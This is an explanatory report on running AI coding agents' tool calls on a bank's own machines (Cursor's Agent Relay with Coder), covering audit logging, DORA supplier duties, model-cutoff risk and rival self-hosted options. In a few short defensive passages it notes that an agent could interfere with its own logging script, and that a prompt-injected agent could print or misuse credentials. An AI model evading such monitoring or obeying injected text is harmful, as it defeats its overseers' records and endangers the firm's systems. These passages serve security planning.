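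Elastic, a company that makes search and monitoring software, used this method after finding that it had no record of what its developers' coding agents did. A 280-line script records each Cursor tool call, and monitoring software already on the machine sends the record to a central database. Elastic logged more than 13 million tool calls from over 1,100 machines after introducing the script in May. It can now search for every machine where an agent read a type of file that often contains private keys. The script covers Cursor's editor and command-line program on Elastic's machines, so a bank would need to adapt and test it for Agent Relay.

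Hooks are less reliable as evidence than Cursor's feed. A reply in the Cursor support forum thread *Project-level afterFileEdit hooks not firing in Cloud Agents* describes them as "fail-open", meaning an error in the script doesn't stop the agent. If the workspace image lacks a program the script needs, the agent can keep working while the bank records nothing. An agent with enough permissions might also interfere with the script. The bank should send each entry out of the workspace immediately and set an alert for sessions that produce no entries. To send the entries, it must add the log server to the list of allowed addresses.

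Investigators then have to connect Agent Firewall's records with Cursor's. Agent Firewall's entries include the workspace's name and a unique identifier, while Cursor's feed identifies the agent conversation. Coder says it provides logs that link the two. Searching by workspace name would mix two machines' activity when a late follow-up gets a new workspace with the old name. Searching by the workspace's identifier avoids this problem.

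## What EU financial rules still require, and the dependence on Cursor

A bank that runs agents' commands on its own machines is still Cursor's customer. On launch day, The Next Web made this its main objection to Agent Relay. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, governs how financial firms manage technology risk, including risk from suppliers. The Next Web argued that DORA's requirements concern the supplier and the contract, wherever the code runs. Cursor still runs the agent loop and the model, so a European bank has to register it as a supplier, include certain terms in the contract and, for critical work, plan how it would stop using Cursor.

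The law itself, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), supports this argument. But some of the duties The Next Web listed apply only to services that support a bank's most important functions, and many uses of a coding agent may not support those functions.

### Why Cursor is still a supplier

DORA covers 20 types of financial firm, including banks, insurers, payment companies and trading venues. It defines an "ICT third-party service provider" as any business that provides ICT (information and communication technology) services, which are digital and data services that users receive through ICT systems "on an ongoing basis". Cursor fits this definition because its cloud runs the model and sends tool calls for as long as a developer's agent is working. The definition doesn't depend on who owns the machine that carries out those calls.

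Where the agents run still affects how much work the bank has to do. Under Article 28, a bank can match its effort to an arrangement's risks and importance to the business. With Agent Relay, the full working copy of the code and the machine's credentials stay inside the bank, so a break-in at Cursor would probably expose less. The bank still has to do a risk assessment, but it can reasonably take this into account.

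The bank also remains fully responsible for its legal obligations, whatever it buys from others. If a failing test prints customers' account numbers and Cursor then leaks the transcript, the bank has to answer to its supervisor, even if it has a claim against Cursor under their contract.

### What DORA requires for every supplier

Before signing a contract, a bank has to assess the contract's risks, check that the supplier is suitable and look for conflicts of interest. The last check is more important since Cursor changed owners, because Cursor offers models from several competing companies and its new owner develops a competing model, Grok. A bank might ask whether Cursor's default settings favor Grok and whether the bank can change them.

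Article 28 also requires the bank to keep a register of all its contracts for ICT services, marking those that support critical or important functions. Supervisors can request the register at any time, and the bank must report to them at least once a year on its new arrangements. According to The Next Web, the register must also show where data is located. Article 28 itself doesn't mention data location, but it leaves the register's details to standard templates drafted by the European supervisory authorities, the EU-level regulators for banking, insurance and financial markets.

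The bank must be able to end any ICT contract for reasons including a serious breach, evidence of weak security and a material change in the supplier's situation that could affect the service. A takeover could count as such a change, but the bank would have to show that it could affect the service. The bank would not have to show this if the contract listed a change of owner as a reason to cancel.

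Article 30 lists what each contract must contain. For a coding agent, the most important items are:

- a full description of the service;
- the countries where the supplier provides the service and processes and stores data, with advance notice of any change;
- terms that protect the data and keep it available;
- the return of the bank's data if the contract ends or the supplier becomes insolvent;
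- help with incidents, either free or at a price agreed in advance;
- cooperation with the bank's supervisors;
- termination rights and minimum notice periods.

The Next Web's summary of Article 30 also lists audit rights and the deletion of data on exit. Article 30 requires audit rights only for critical or important functions, and it requires the supplier to return data but does not mention deletion. Cursor keeps transcripts indefinitely by default, so a bank that wants them deleted when the contract ends should ask for a specific clause.

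### What critical functions add

If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also include precise performance targets and give the bank and its supervisor unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the supplier. The supplier has to test its own emergency plans and take part in the bank's security tests, in which specialists imitate real attackers. The contract must also require the supplier to keep the service running for a transition period while the bank moves to another service.

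The bank needs a documented and tested plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting its business. It must also tell its supervisor about the planned contract and consider how easily it could replace the supplier. The European Commission has added rules on the policy a bank needs for these services.

The contract must also state whether the supplier may subcontract a service that supports a critical function, and on what conditions. Cursor relies on outside companies for many of its models, so a bank could be depending on OpenAI or Anthropic without having a contract with either. The EU's detailed rules on subcontracting, which Springlex (2025) reproduces, begin with the problem that such indirect reliance can make it harder for a firm to identify and manage its risks.

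### Whether a coding agent supports a critical function

Under DORA, a function is critical or important if disrupting it would materially harm the firm's financial performance or the soundness or continuity of its services. It also qualifies if performing it poorly would materially impair the firm's compliance with its license or with financial law. The European supervisory authorities don't appear to have published guidance on how this applies to coding agents, so each bank has to assess that for itself.

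A bank that uses agents to write tests and tidy old code has a good case that they don't support a critical function. If Cursor failed for a month, the work would fall behind, but customers could still make payments. If another bank used agents for most of the maintenance on its payment system and had cut the team that used to do it, its supervisor could reasonably expect it to meet the stricter requirements. If Cursor failed on the day someone found a serious flaw in that system, the bank might not be able to fix it quickly.

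Faulty code is harder to classify. An agent's mistake could stop payments even if Cursor never fails, which suggests that any agent working on the payment system supports a critical function. But the bank normally reviews and tests a change before releasing it, so the mistake should cause harm only if those checks also fail. The argument for the lighter requirements is therefore weaker if the bank lets agents merge their own changes.

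Whether Cursor counts as critical can also change as developers use agents more. At Cursor, the share of merged pull requests that came from cloud agents roughly doubled in four months. If a bank classified Cursor as non-critical during a trial, that classification could be wrong by the end of the year. DORA requires the bank to tell its supervisor when a function becomes critical, and by then Cursor may have little reason to agree to audit rights that the original contract left out. A bank that expects its use to grow should negotiate for those rights at the start.

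Alternatively, the bank could keep agents away from its critical systems. It would have to exclude the payment system's repository from both the agents' Git credentials and Cursor's own access. A separate pool for less important code wouldn't be enough, because a general pool accepts requests for any repository.

### Whether Coder is a second supplier

Coder's position is less clear because the bank runs Coder's software on its own infrastructure. DORA's definition covers services provided on an ongoing basis and doesn't mention software licenses. A bank that bought a program once and received nothing further from the seller could argue that it was receiving no service. But Agent Relay requires Coder's Premium license, and the bank will need regular updates to keep up with Cursor's changes. If the contract also includes technical support, Coder looks much more like a service provider.

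The definition does include hardware services that include technical support through the manufacturer's software updates. Although this wording concerns hardware, it shows that a supplier can provide an ICT service for equipment on the customer's premises. A bank should check how the register's official templates treat licensed software before leaving Coder out. If this is still unclear, registering Coder is the safer choice, because adding an extra entry is much less trouble than explaining a missing one to a supervisor.

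Coder may be the more important of the two suppliers. If the bank's human developers also work in Coder workspaces, a fault in Coder's software could stop both them and the agents, while a failure at Cursor would stop only the agents. But the bank controls its installed copy of Coder and could probably keep using it for a while if Coder went out of business.

### What Agent Relay contributes

The table applies the main duties to a bank that uses Agent Relay.

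| Duty | Applies to | How Agent Relay helps | What the bank still needs from Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register the supplier | Every contract | It doesn't, and Coder may need an entry too | The name of the contracting company and the services it provides |
| Specify locations | Every contract | The bank chooses where workspaces run | Where Cursor processes and stores code, and notice of changes |
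| Protect data | Every contract | The full working copy stays with the bank | Protection for prompts, code excerpts and transcripts |
| Get data back | Every contract | Pushed code is already on the bank's Git host | Access to stored conversations, even after insolvency |
| Handle incidents | Every contract | Coder's records show whose workspace was involved | Help with the investigation, at no cost or a set price |
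| Audit the supplier | Critical functions | The bank can inspect its own workspaces | Inspection rights for the bank and its supervisor |
| Plan an exit | Critical functions | The workspaces can run other agents | A transition period with continued service |

Agent Relay helps most with the parts of the arrangement the bank runs itself. Even The Next Web called the audit log "a genuine compliance artefact". For example, the log can help a bank show its supervisor which employee's agent changed a payment calculation, if the bank has set up the necessary records. The log can't show what happened to the code after Cursor received it.

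Coder partly conceded the point in its post of 9 September on the limits of self-hosted execution, where it named DORA among the rules that can restrict where parts of the AI system run. That overstates DORA's restrictions on location. Articles 28 and 30 require a bank to assess a supplier, agree on specific terms and keep records, but they don't forbid the bank from using a model in the supplier's cloud. Coder also used the post to announce the general release of its own self-hosted agent, so it had a commercial reason to emphasize the limits of the cloud.

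A bank can therefore use Agent Relay and comply with DORA if Cursor agrees to the necessary terms. That agreement matters more than where the workspaces run. Audit rights are a particular concern, because a fast-growing software company may be reluctant to give them to each customer. A bank should agree on terms with Cursor before it spends months building templates and firewall rules.

### What OpenAI's decision revealed about the dependence

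Decisions by Cursor's suppliers can affect its customers. On 28 August, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, its contract gave it a limited period to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed and said it would not supply future models, including its forthcoming Astra.

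OpenAI objected to Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, writing that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It cited a contract with Twitter that was broken after Musk bought the company, and Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now both part of SpaceX. OpenAI praised Cursor's team and acknowledged that developers using its models would be most affected. A bank could have checked Cursor's security and finances thoroughly before signing and still not have foreseen this.

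Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, said the company was talking to OpenAI, and Anthropic said it would add computing power for its Claude models in Cursor, according to a news report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext. Cursor could also offer Grok 4.5, which it had released with SpaceXAI in July.

The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) explained that, since September 2025, EU rules have let cloud customers switch providers on two months' notice and move their data within 30 days. Those rules don't help customers whose provider withdraws, and it is unclear whether they cover access to an AI model at all.

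DORA partly fills this gap for banks. If Cursor supports a critical function, its contract with the bank must provide a transition period, so Cursor couldn't end the service immediately. But that contract doesn't bind OpenAI. If Cursor kept the agents running on a different model, whether it was in breach would depend on how the contract describes the service. A bank that needs a particular model should name it in that description and require Cursor to pass on any notice of the model's withdrawal immediately.

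Nobody lost access, because OpenAI extended the November deadline and then announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December that keeps its models in Cursor. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the deal includes stronger protections around how customers and companies can use OpenAI's models and their outputs. Cursor now offers the full GPT-6 family, including Astra. Reuters also described the deal as a reversal of the August plan in *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026). OpenAI's short statement on X didn't give the length of the agreement or the conditions for cancelling it.

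### Planning for the loss of a model, or of Cursor

Agent Relay would not have protected the bank from a cutoff, because Cursor supplies the models. The bank's workspaces would have kept working, but developers would have had to choose a different model. If the bank had approved only OpenAI's models, its agents would have stopped until it approved another company to receive its code. If that approval took four months, the bank would have been without agents for about six weeks, even if it had started on the day of OpenAI's announcement. Approving models from at least two companies in advance would avoid the interruption.

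Constantin noted that developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys at standard prices. A bank could do this through a company account, but OpenAI would then be a direct supplier, with its own contract and register entry.

Losing Cursor itself would be much more serious. The worker carries out only the tool calls that Cursor sends, so the bank can't keep it running by connecting it to another company's model. Coder could still build workspaces, and Agent Relay also supports Claude Code, but the bank would need a contract with Anthropic and a template for the new agent. The bank would also lose Cursor's automations, model restrictions and spending limits, and any conversations it hadn't saved.

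A bank could test its exit plan by blocking Cursor's addresses for a day and having several developers use the replacement for their usual tasks, such as fixing the currency-rounding test and getting the change through review. This would show whether the new agent can reach the right repositories and whether the bank's logs still record its actions. DORA requires a tested plan only for critical functions, but a bank with hundreds of developers using Cursor has good reason to run the test anyway.

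The change of owner has also reduced some risks. Cursor brought in $608 million of revenue between the completion of the takeover and 30 September, according to *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026). That revenue and a very large parent company make a sudden insolvency seem less likely. Access to Grok also makes Cursor less dependent on outside model companies. However, the bank becomes more dependent on SpaceX, which now controls both the agent loop and one of the main replacements if another company withdraws its model.

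The bank also needs to update its records. Ehsan reported that Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, still exists as a subsidiary of SpaceX. The renaming alone doesn't change which company the bank has a contract with, but the bank should check whether the contract has been transferred to another part of the group. If the bank buys other technology services from SpaceX, it should assess them together with Cursor, because DORA requires banks to consider the risk of using closely connected suppliers for critical functions.

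### Approval for US government and defense work

Coder also aimed Agent Relay at government and defense agencies, which have their own approval processes. US federal agencies generally need cloud services to be authorized under FedRAMP, a government security assessment program, and defense work can require further approval. In its coverage of the launch, The Next Web reported no such clearance for Cursor, and neither Coder nor Cursor appears to have announced one since.

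An agency that ran the workspace on its own network would still need approval, because Cursor's cloud would receive the code that the model reads. Until Cursor announces an authorization that covers its cloud agents, an agency should treat Agent Relay as unapproved for work that requires authorization.

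## Other ways to run a coding agent under the customer's control

Agent Relay is one of several ways to run a coding agent's commands on machines that the customer controls. The options differ in who runs the agent loop, inference, the tool calls and the machines. In the table, the customer's machines include those it rents in its own cloud account. Claude Managed Agents is Anthropic's platform for companies that want to build their own agents.

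| Option | Agent loop | Inference | Tool calls | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor-hosted agents | Cursor | Cursor or a model company | Cursor | Cursor |
| Cursor workers on Kubernetes | Cursor | Cursor or a model company | Customer | Customer |
| Cursor workers with a sandbox partner | Cursor | Cursor or a model company | Customer | Usually the partner |
| Agent Relay with Cursor | Cursor | Cursor or a model company | Customer | Customer |
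| Claude Code in self-hosted environments | Customer | Anthropic, Amazon or Google | Customer | Customer |
| Claude Managed Agents with self-hosted sandboxes | Anthropic | Anthropic | Customer | Customer or a sandbox provider |
| Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents | Customer | Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft | Customer | Customer |
| Coder Agents | Customer | A model company or the customer | Customer | Customer |

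Only Coder Agents lets a customer run all four. According to Cursor, most of its customers don't need to run any of them.

### When Cursor's own machines are enough

Cursor says the agents it hosts meet the requirements of over 80% of its customers. It doesn't explain how it got this figure. The figure covers customers of every kind, so the share could be much lower among banks. Cursor offers three questions to help a firm decide whether to self-host, and a yes to any of them is a reason to do so.

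Cursor first asks whether a written policy requires the working copy of the code and the tool calls to stay inside the firm's network. It says this requirement usually comes from a compliance or security policy, not a team's preference.

Under Cursor's guide, the need for internal services is a reason to self-host only if Cursor's machines can't reach them. Pertschuk put it more broadly, giving direct access to internal services as a common reason to self-host. Cursor's machines can reach most private networks through Tailscale, which joins separate machines into one private network, or PrivateLink, Amazon's private connection between cloud accounts. Cursor also supports private connections to company-run Git servers and package registries. An agent on Cursor's machines could therefore run the currency-rounding test against the bank's internal database, unless the bank's policy forbids it.

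Finally, Cursor asks whether a customer needs an unusual operating system, special hardware or a disk that keeps a large repository between sessions. Cursor's own machines run Ubuntu, a version of Linux, so an agent can't use them to build an iPhone app, which requires a Mac. Agent Relay wouldn't help a firm that wants a persistent disk, because it deletes each workspace.

A firm that self-hosts takes over work that Cursor would otherwise do. Its team has to update the images and the worker software, reset machines between sessions, provide enough capacity, replace credentials and deal with failures at any hour. Cursor suggests trying self-hosting on a single machine with My Machines before building a pool. The trial would show whether an agent can build the firm's code, but not whether the team can keep hundreds of workers running.

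### Running Cursor's workers without Coder

A firm can self-host without Coder. If it already uses Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, it can start from a template that Cursor publishes. The template installs Cursor's controller, which creates a Pod (a group of containers that Kubernetes runs as a unit) for each request it claims. Kubernetes then finds a machine with room for the Pod.

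The controller can instead keep a set number of Pods ready and check every 60 seconds whether any are missing. In this mode, a firm should run only one controller per pool, because two could each replace the same missing Pod.

Cursor gives conflicting instructions for Kubernetes. *Integrations* still directs customers with large pools to an older program, the Kubernetes operator, but Cursor's guide to pools calls the operator deprecated and tells new customers to use the template. The guide is the better one for new customers to follow, since Cursor is retiring the operator. Firms that already run the operator can keep using it for now.

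With the template, a bank has to work out for itself whose credentials each agent should use. Cursor passes the developer's Cursor user number to the script that starts each worker, but doesn't list an email address among the values it passes. To give each agent its developer's Git access, the bank would have to match user numbers to employees or write a controller that reads the email address from the queue. The script also receives the team's service key, which Agent Relay keeps out of the workspace.

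The seven other launch partners also supply machines. AWS Lambda and Vercel run each request in a Firecracker microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly and has its own operating system. Cloudflare's template starts a container for each request. Daytona offers Linux containers, Linux virtual machines and Windows environments, and deletes each one when its worker exits. Namespace provides real Macs for building Apple software. Modal offers a separate sandbox, an isolated environment that the customer can tailor to each session.

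E2B, the remaining partner, has a setup much like Agent Relay's. The customer starts a program called a dispatcher, gives it keys for Cursor and E2B, and chooses a region in the United States, Europe or Asia-Pacific. The dispatcher creates a sandbox for each request, up to 20 at a time by default, and leaves further requests in Cursor's queue. The customer has to keep the dispatcher running, because a new request can't wake it.

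E2B handles two problems better than Agent Relay. It hibernates idle sandboxes by default, so the agent keeps its unfinished work even if a follow-up arrives late. It also supplies the Git credential through a proxy instead of storing it in the sandbox, so an agent that follows malicious instructions couldn't print the credential, though it could still misuse its access to the repository.

Most of these partners run the machines in their own clouds, which is a serious drawback for a bank. If the bank's policy requires code to stay on its own infrastructure, moving the code from Cursor's machines to E2B's still breaks that policy, and it adds another supplier for the bank to register under DORA. Lambda runs in the customer's own Amazon account, which many firms treat as part of their network. Vercel's sandboxes can also use the customer's own cloud, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude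 Managed Agents*.

Cursor describes the partners' guides and its own templates as reference architectures. The customer remains responsible for the worker image, secrets and scaling, and for testing the system before developers depend on it.

### What Agent Relay adds for an existing Coder customer

A firm whose developers already work in Coder can use the same templates, network rules, Git connections and audit log for Cursor's agents. Agent Relay also matches requests to developers and cleans up workspaces. A firm using the Kubernetes template would have to build much of that itself.

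In return, the firm needs Coder's Premium license on top of Cursor's Enterprise plan, and it has to maintain the relay and its provisioners. It also still has to do most of the work on Cursor's list.

For a firm already paying for Premium, the extra cost is mainly machines and staff time. A firm that has never used Coder would also have to install and run the Coder platform, so it should probably start with the Kubernetes template unless it also wants Coder workspaces for its human developers.

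### Claude Code in self-hosted environments

Anthropic's nearest equivalent to Self-Hosted Machines is part of Claude Code. A developer starts a session from the web, a Claude app or the terminal and picks an "environment", Anthropic's term for a pool. According to Anthropic's *Self-hosted environments*, a program called a runner then claims the session, copies the repository and starts Claude Code on the customer's machine. Like Cursor, Anthropic says most teams are better off using the machines it hosts.

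A Cursor worker only carries out tool calls, but Claude Code also calls the model, so its agent loop runs on the customer's machine. Anthropic keeps the queue and the stored sessions. Coder's documentation describes Agent Relay as leaving orchestration with the provider whichever agent the customer uses, but this is only partly true for Claude Code.

Because the loop runs on the customer's own machines, the customer has some choice about where model requests go. They go to Anthropic by default, but customers can send them through their own accounts on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, two services that run AI models. Each session still sends its prompts, responses and tool results to Anthropic, which stores the transcript so the developer can resume on another device. A customer that chose Bedrock to keep its code from Anthropic would therefore send the code to both Amazon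 and Anthropic.

Bedrock or Google Cloud makes sense for a firm that has to pay for models, or control access to them, through its own cloud account. But the rules that administrators set on Anthropic's website don't apply to these sessions, so the firm has to put them in the runner's image. Claude Code also needs to read the cloud credential during the session, so an agent misled by a prompt injection can read it too. An attacker could use a stolen credential to run models at the firm's expense. Anthropic therefore tells customers to give the credential permission only to call the models they need.

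Self-hosted environments are in public beta on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans. Organizations that have turned on zero data retention or Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, can't use them. The zero data retention restriction still applies with Bedrock or Google Cloud, because Anthropic still stores the transcript.

Any member of the customer's Anthropic organization can start a session in any of the organization's environments, so Anthropic advises customers to keep only data and credentials that every member may read on these machines. Agent Relay should help limit access, because it refuses developers who don't belong to the pool's Coder organization. A bank could use this to keep contractors out of the payments team's pool.

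Anthropic's own tools are better in two other ways. Several copies of its orchestrator, which starts runners on demand, can serve the same environment, so new sessions can still start if one copy fails. Agent Relay can't do this. Anthropic also lets a firm add a script that saves uncommitted work to a separate branch when a session ends. The script has 60 seconds to finish by default and can't run if the machine suddenly loses power.

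### Claude Managed Agents

A company might use Claude Managed Agents to build an internal tool that repairs failed software builds overnight. Anthropic normally runs the whole service. With self-hosted sandboxes, Anthropic still runs the model and the agent loop, but a worker program controlled by the company carries out the tool calls, either on the company's own machines or on those of a provider such as Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal or Vercel. Anthropic says Rogo, which makes AI software for financial institutions, is building an analyst agent this way with Vercel.

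This division of work and its limits are close to Cursor's. According to Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, tool inputs and outputs still go to Anthropic, and neither zero data retention nor HIPAA coverage is available. The feature is in beta. Anthropic also rejects sessions that use its built-in way of attaching a GitHub repository, so a coding agent has to get its code another way.

On 12 November, Anthropic opened a private beta in which the customer runs everything except the model. According to Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026), the customer operates the server, the database of past sessions and the workers. Model requests go to Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft, either directly or through the customer's own gateway. Customers must request access through their Anthropic account team.

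Pogorelec (2026), in *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment*, noted that Claude still runs outside the customer's network. Vonk (2026), in *Self-hosted Managed Agents*, added that the model receives file contents and command output as well as the developer's question. The service is therefore only partly "inside your security perimeter".

Vonk, who read the documentation but didn't run the software, found two more details that matter to a security team. If the customer uses Anthropic's own API, every model request carries identifiers for the session, the agent and the environment, and no setting removes them. If a safety filter refuses a request, a different Claude model may answer it without anyone being notified. The customer can turn this fallback off, and a bank that has approved only particular models should do so.

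The customer may be able to avoid Anthropic's retention limits by storing the session history in its own database, because a zero-retention agreement can then cover the model requests. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* restricts this exception to "Legacy ZDR", so a bank should ask whether its agreement qualifies. The bank also has to delete old sessions, because the server does not delete them automatically.

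### Coder Agents and self-hosted models

Coder Agents, Coder's own agent, has been generally available since 9 September. Its agent loop runs in the customer's Coder control plane, and it creates a workspace only when it needs to run code. Developers give it tasks in a chat, and other programs can start it through an API. It doesn't use Cursor's cloud, so Cursor receives no code and keeps no transcripts.

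The customer can use models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Amazon Bedrock, or a model on its own machines. This choice determines whether code leaves the network. With a model in OpenAI's cloud, for example, the loop has to send OpenAI the code that the model reads. When Coder (2026) announced the beta in May, it said that firms could use the agent "without sending source code, prompts, or model interactions outside their network perimeter", which can't be true in that case. Coder's documentation correctly says that Coder Agents calls out to whichever model provider the customer has configured.

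If the bank used an outside model for the currency-rounding fix, the model provider would receive the rounding function and the test output, but Cursor wouldn't. If the model ran in the bank's data center, the agent could fix the test even on an air-gapped network, without sending anything outside. The bank would then need enough graphics processors to serve all its developers, and it could use only models it can install itself.

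Coder Agents may also suit unattended work better than Agent Relay, which rejects requests without a developer's email address. According to Coder, nearly 70% of Coder Agents workloads in the beta came through the API. A few automations that ran often could account for much of that share, but at least some customers were using the agent for more than chat.

A firm can use different products for different code. A bank could use Cursor through Agent Relay for most repositories and reserve Coder Agents, with a model running on its own machines, for code that policy forbids it to send outside. Developers would have to learn two tools, and the platform team would have to maintain both.

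A firm can't easily tell how much quality, if any, it would lose by replacing Cursor with Coder Agents. Coder hasn't published prices or success rates for its agent, and no one appears to have published an independent comparison of the quality or cost of these self-hosted options. Two products that use the same model can still differ in quality, because each product's agent loop determines what information the model sees and which tools it can use.

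A bank could run its own trial by giving each agent the same 50 old bugs and counting the fixes that pass review. For cost, it should add up licenses, model use, machines (including idle time) and the hours its staff spend on upkeep. Suppose one agent fixes 35 bugs and the other 30, or 70% and 60%. If the results are independent, the standard error of that ten-point difference is

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 50 + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.095, or 9.5 percentage points.

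A gap of that size could easily be due to chance. With 400 bugs and the same success rates, the standard error would fall to about 3.4 points, and the bank could be fairly confident that the first agent was better.
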